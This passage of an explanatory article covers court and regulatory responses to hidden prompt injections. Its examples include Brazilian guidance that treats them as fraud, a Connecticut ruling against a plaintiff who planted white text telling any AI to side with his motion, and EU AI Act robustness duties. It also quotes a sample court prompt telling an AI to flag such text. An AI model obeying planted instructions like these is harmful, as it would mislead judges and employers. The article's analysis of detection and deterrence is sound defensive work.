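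The Minas Gerais guidance, which came out a week before the Parauapebas ruling, treats hidden instructions as deliberate fraud. It treats the better-known problem of lawyers citing cases that an LLM invented as negligence, since the lawyer failed to check them. According to the guidance, existing Brazilian law allows a judge to respond to hidden instructions by fining the party, reporting the lawyer to the bar and informing prosecutors, who may treat the act as a crime.

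For one of these fines, the CIJMG guidance suggests that the judge first ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt, which gives someone who used an odd template a chance to explain. But it also offers a sample prompt instructing the court's AI to ignore hidden instructions, report them and draft a ruling with the maximum fine. This could undermine the first recommendation, because a judge who receives a finished ruling against a party may be less inclined to ask questions, and the AI could be wrong.

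The bar association in the state of Rondônia acted even faster, suspending a lawyer during its investigation and before the court had formally notified the association, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). It cited the seriousness of the allegations and the public attention.

### The Connecticut case

The first American sanction for this seems to be a Connecticut ruling of 6 August 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a clerk had denied a self-represented man's request for a default judgment. Techdirt's *Prompt injection stories* reports that a motion he filed on 24 July contained tiny white text telling any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse the clerk's decision.

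The court found the hidden text without special software, after noticing that two of the plaintiff's filings had more white space than his others, according to 404 Media's *Person hides prompt injection in legal filing*. The judge, Walter Spader, ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him not to hide text. The plaintiff then hid more text, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing. He said the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke.

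Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision at length. Spader didn't believe the explanation. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect on any ruling, but he held that the attempt itself was wrong. He compared it to a private message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer. He wrote that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote".

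Connecticut's new court rule on AI requires people to check what an AI produces but doesn't cover text planted to mislead one, so Spader relied on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings. He also cited a Brazilian decision that he had translated with Google's Gemini.

The judge took away the plaintiff's right to file documents electronically but didn't fine him. The plaintiff must now file on paper, where hidden text is useless unless someone scans the document and the scanner picks it up. He can continue his case and may still use AI to help write his filings, provided he checks the results. The penalty is mild, but it prevents him from repeating the offence.

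### Who is afraid of getting caught?

These cases don't show how many litigants have hidden instructions without anyone noticing, so it's too early to know whether the penalties work. The penalties should deter lawyers more than job applicants, because a lawyer can lose far more than the case.

The usual penalty for a job applicant is rejection. Suppose that an applicant has a chance a of getting an interview with an honest résumé and a chance b with hidden text that nobody notices. If the employer notices hidden text with probability d and always rejects the applicant, the trick pays when

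(1 − d) × b > a.

An applicant whose chance of an interview would rise from 2% to 4% with hidden text benefits from using it unless the employer catches and rejects at least half of those who do. An applicant whose chance would rise from 50% to 60% benefits only if the employer catches less than about 17%. The threat of rejection therefore deters people who would probably have got an interview anyway more than it deters those who had little chance of one.

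A shared blacklist would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also make every false alarm much more harmful. Reading only the visible text seems better. It makes b equal to a, so hiding text is no longer worthwhile if there is any chance of getting caught. Applicants who don't know this may still try it, but they won't take anyone else's place.

### European rules from December 2027

The European Union's AI Act will require the makers of some automated assessors to protect their systems against manipulation. Annex III of the Act lists certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including software that evaluates learning outcomes or filters job applications. Peer review of research papers isn't on the list.

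Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent and detect inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction seems to be such an input, but it is less clear whether a memorised template or a flattering abstract is, since the writer is supposed to choose the words.

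Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A recruiter who sees only a score and a convincing explanation would have trouble doing this.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in education and employment. The human oversight duties haven't changed, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules don't oblige a company that sells résumé screening software in Europe to test it against white text.
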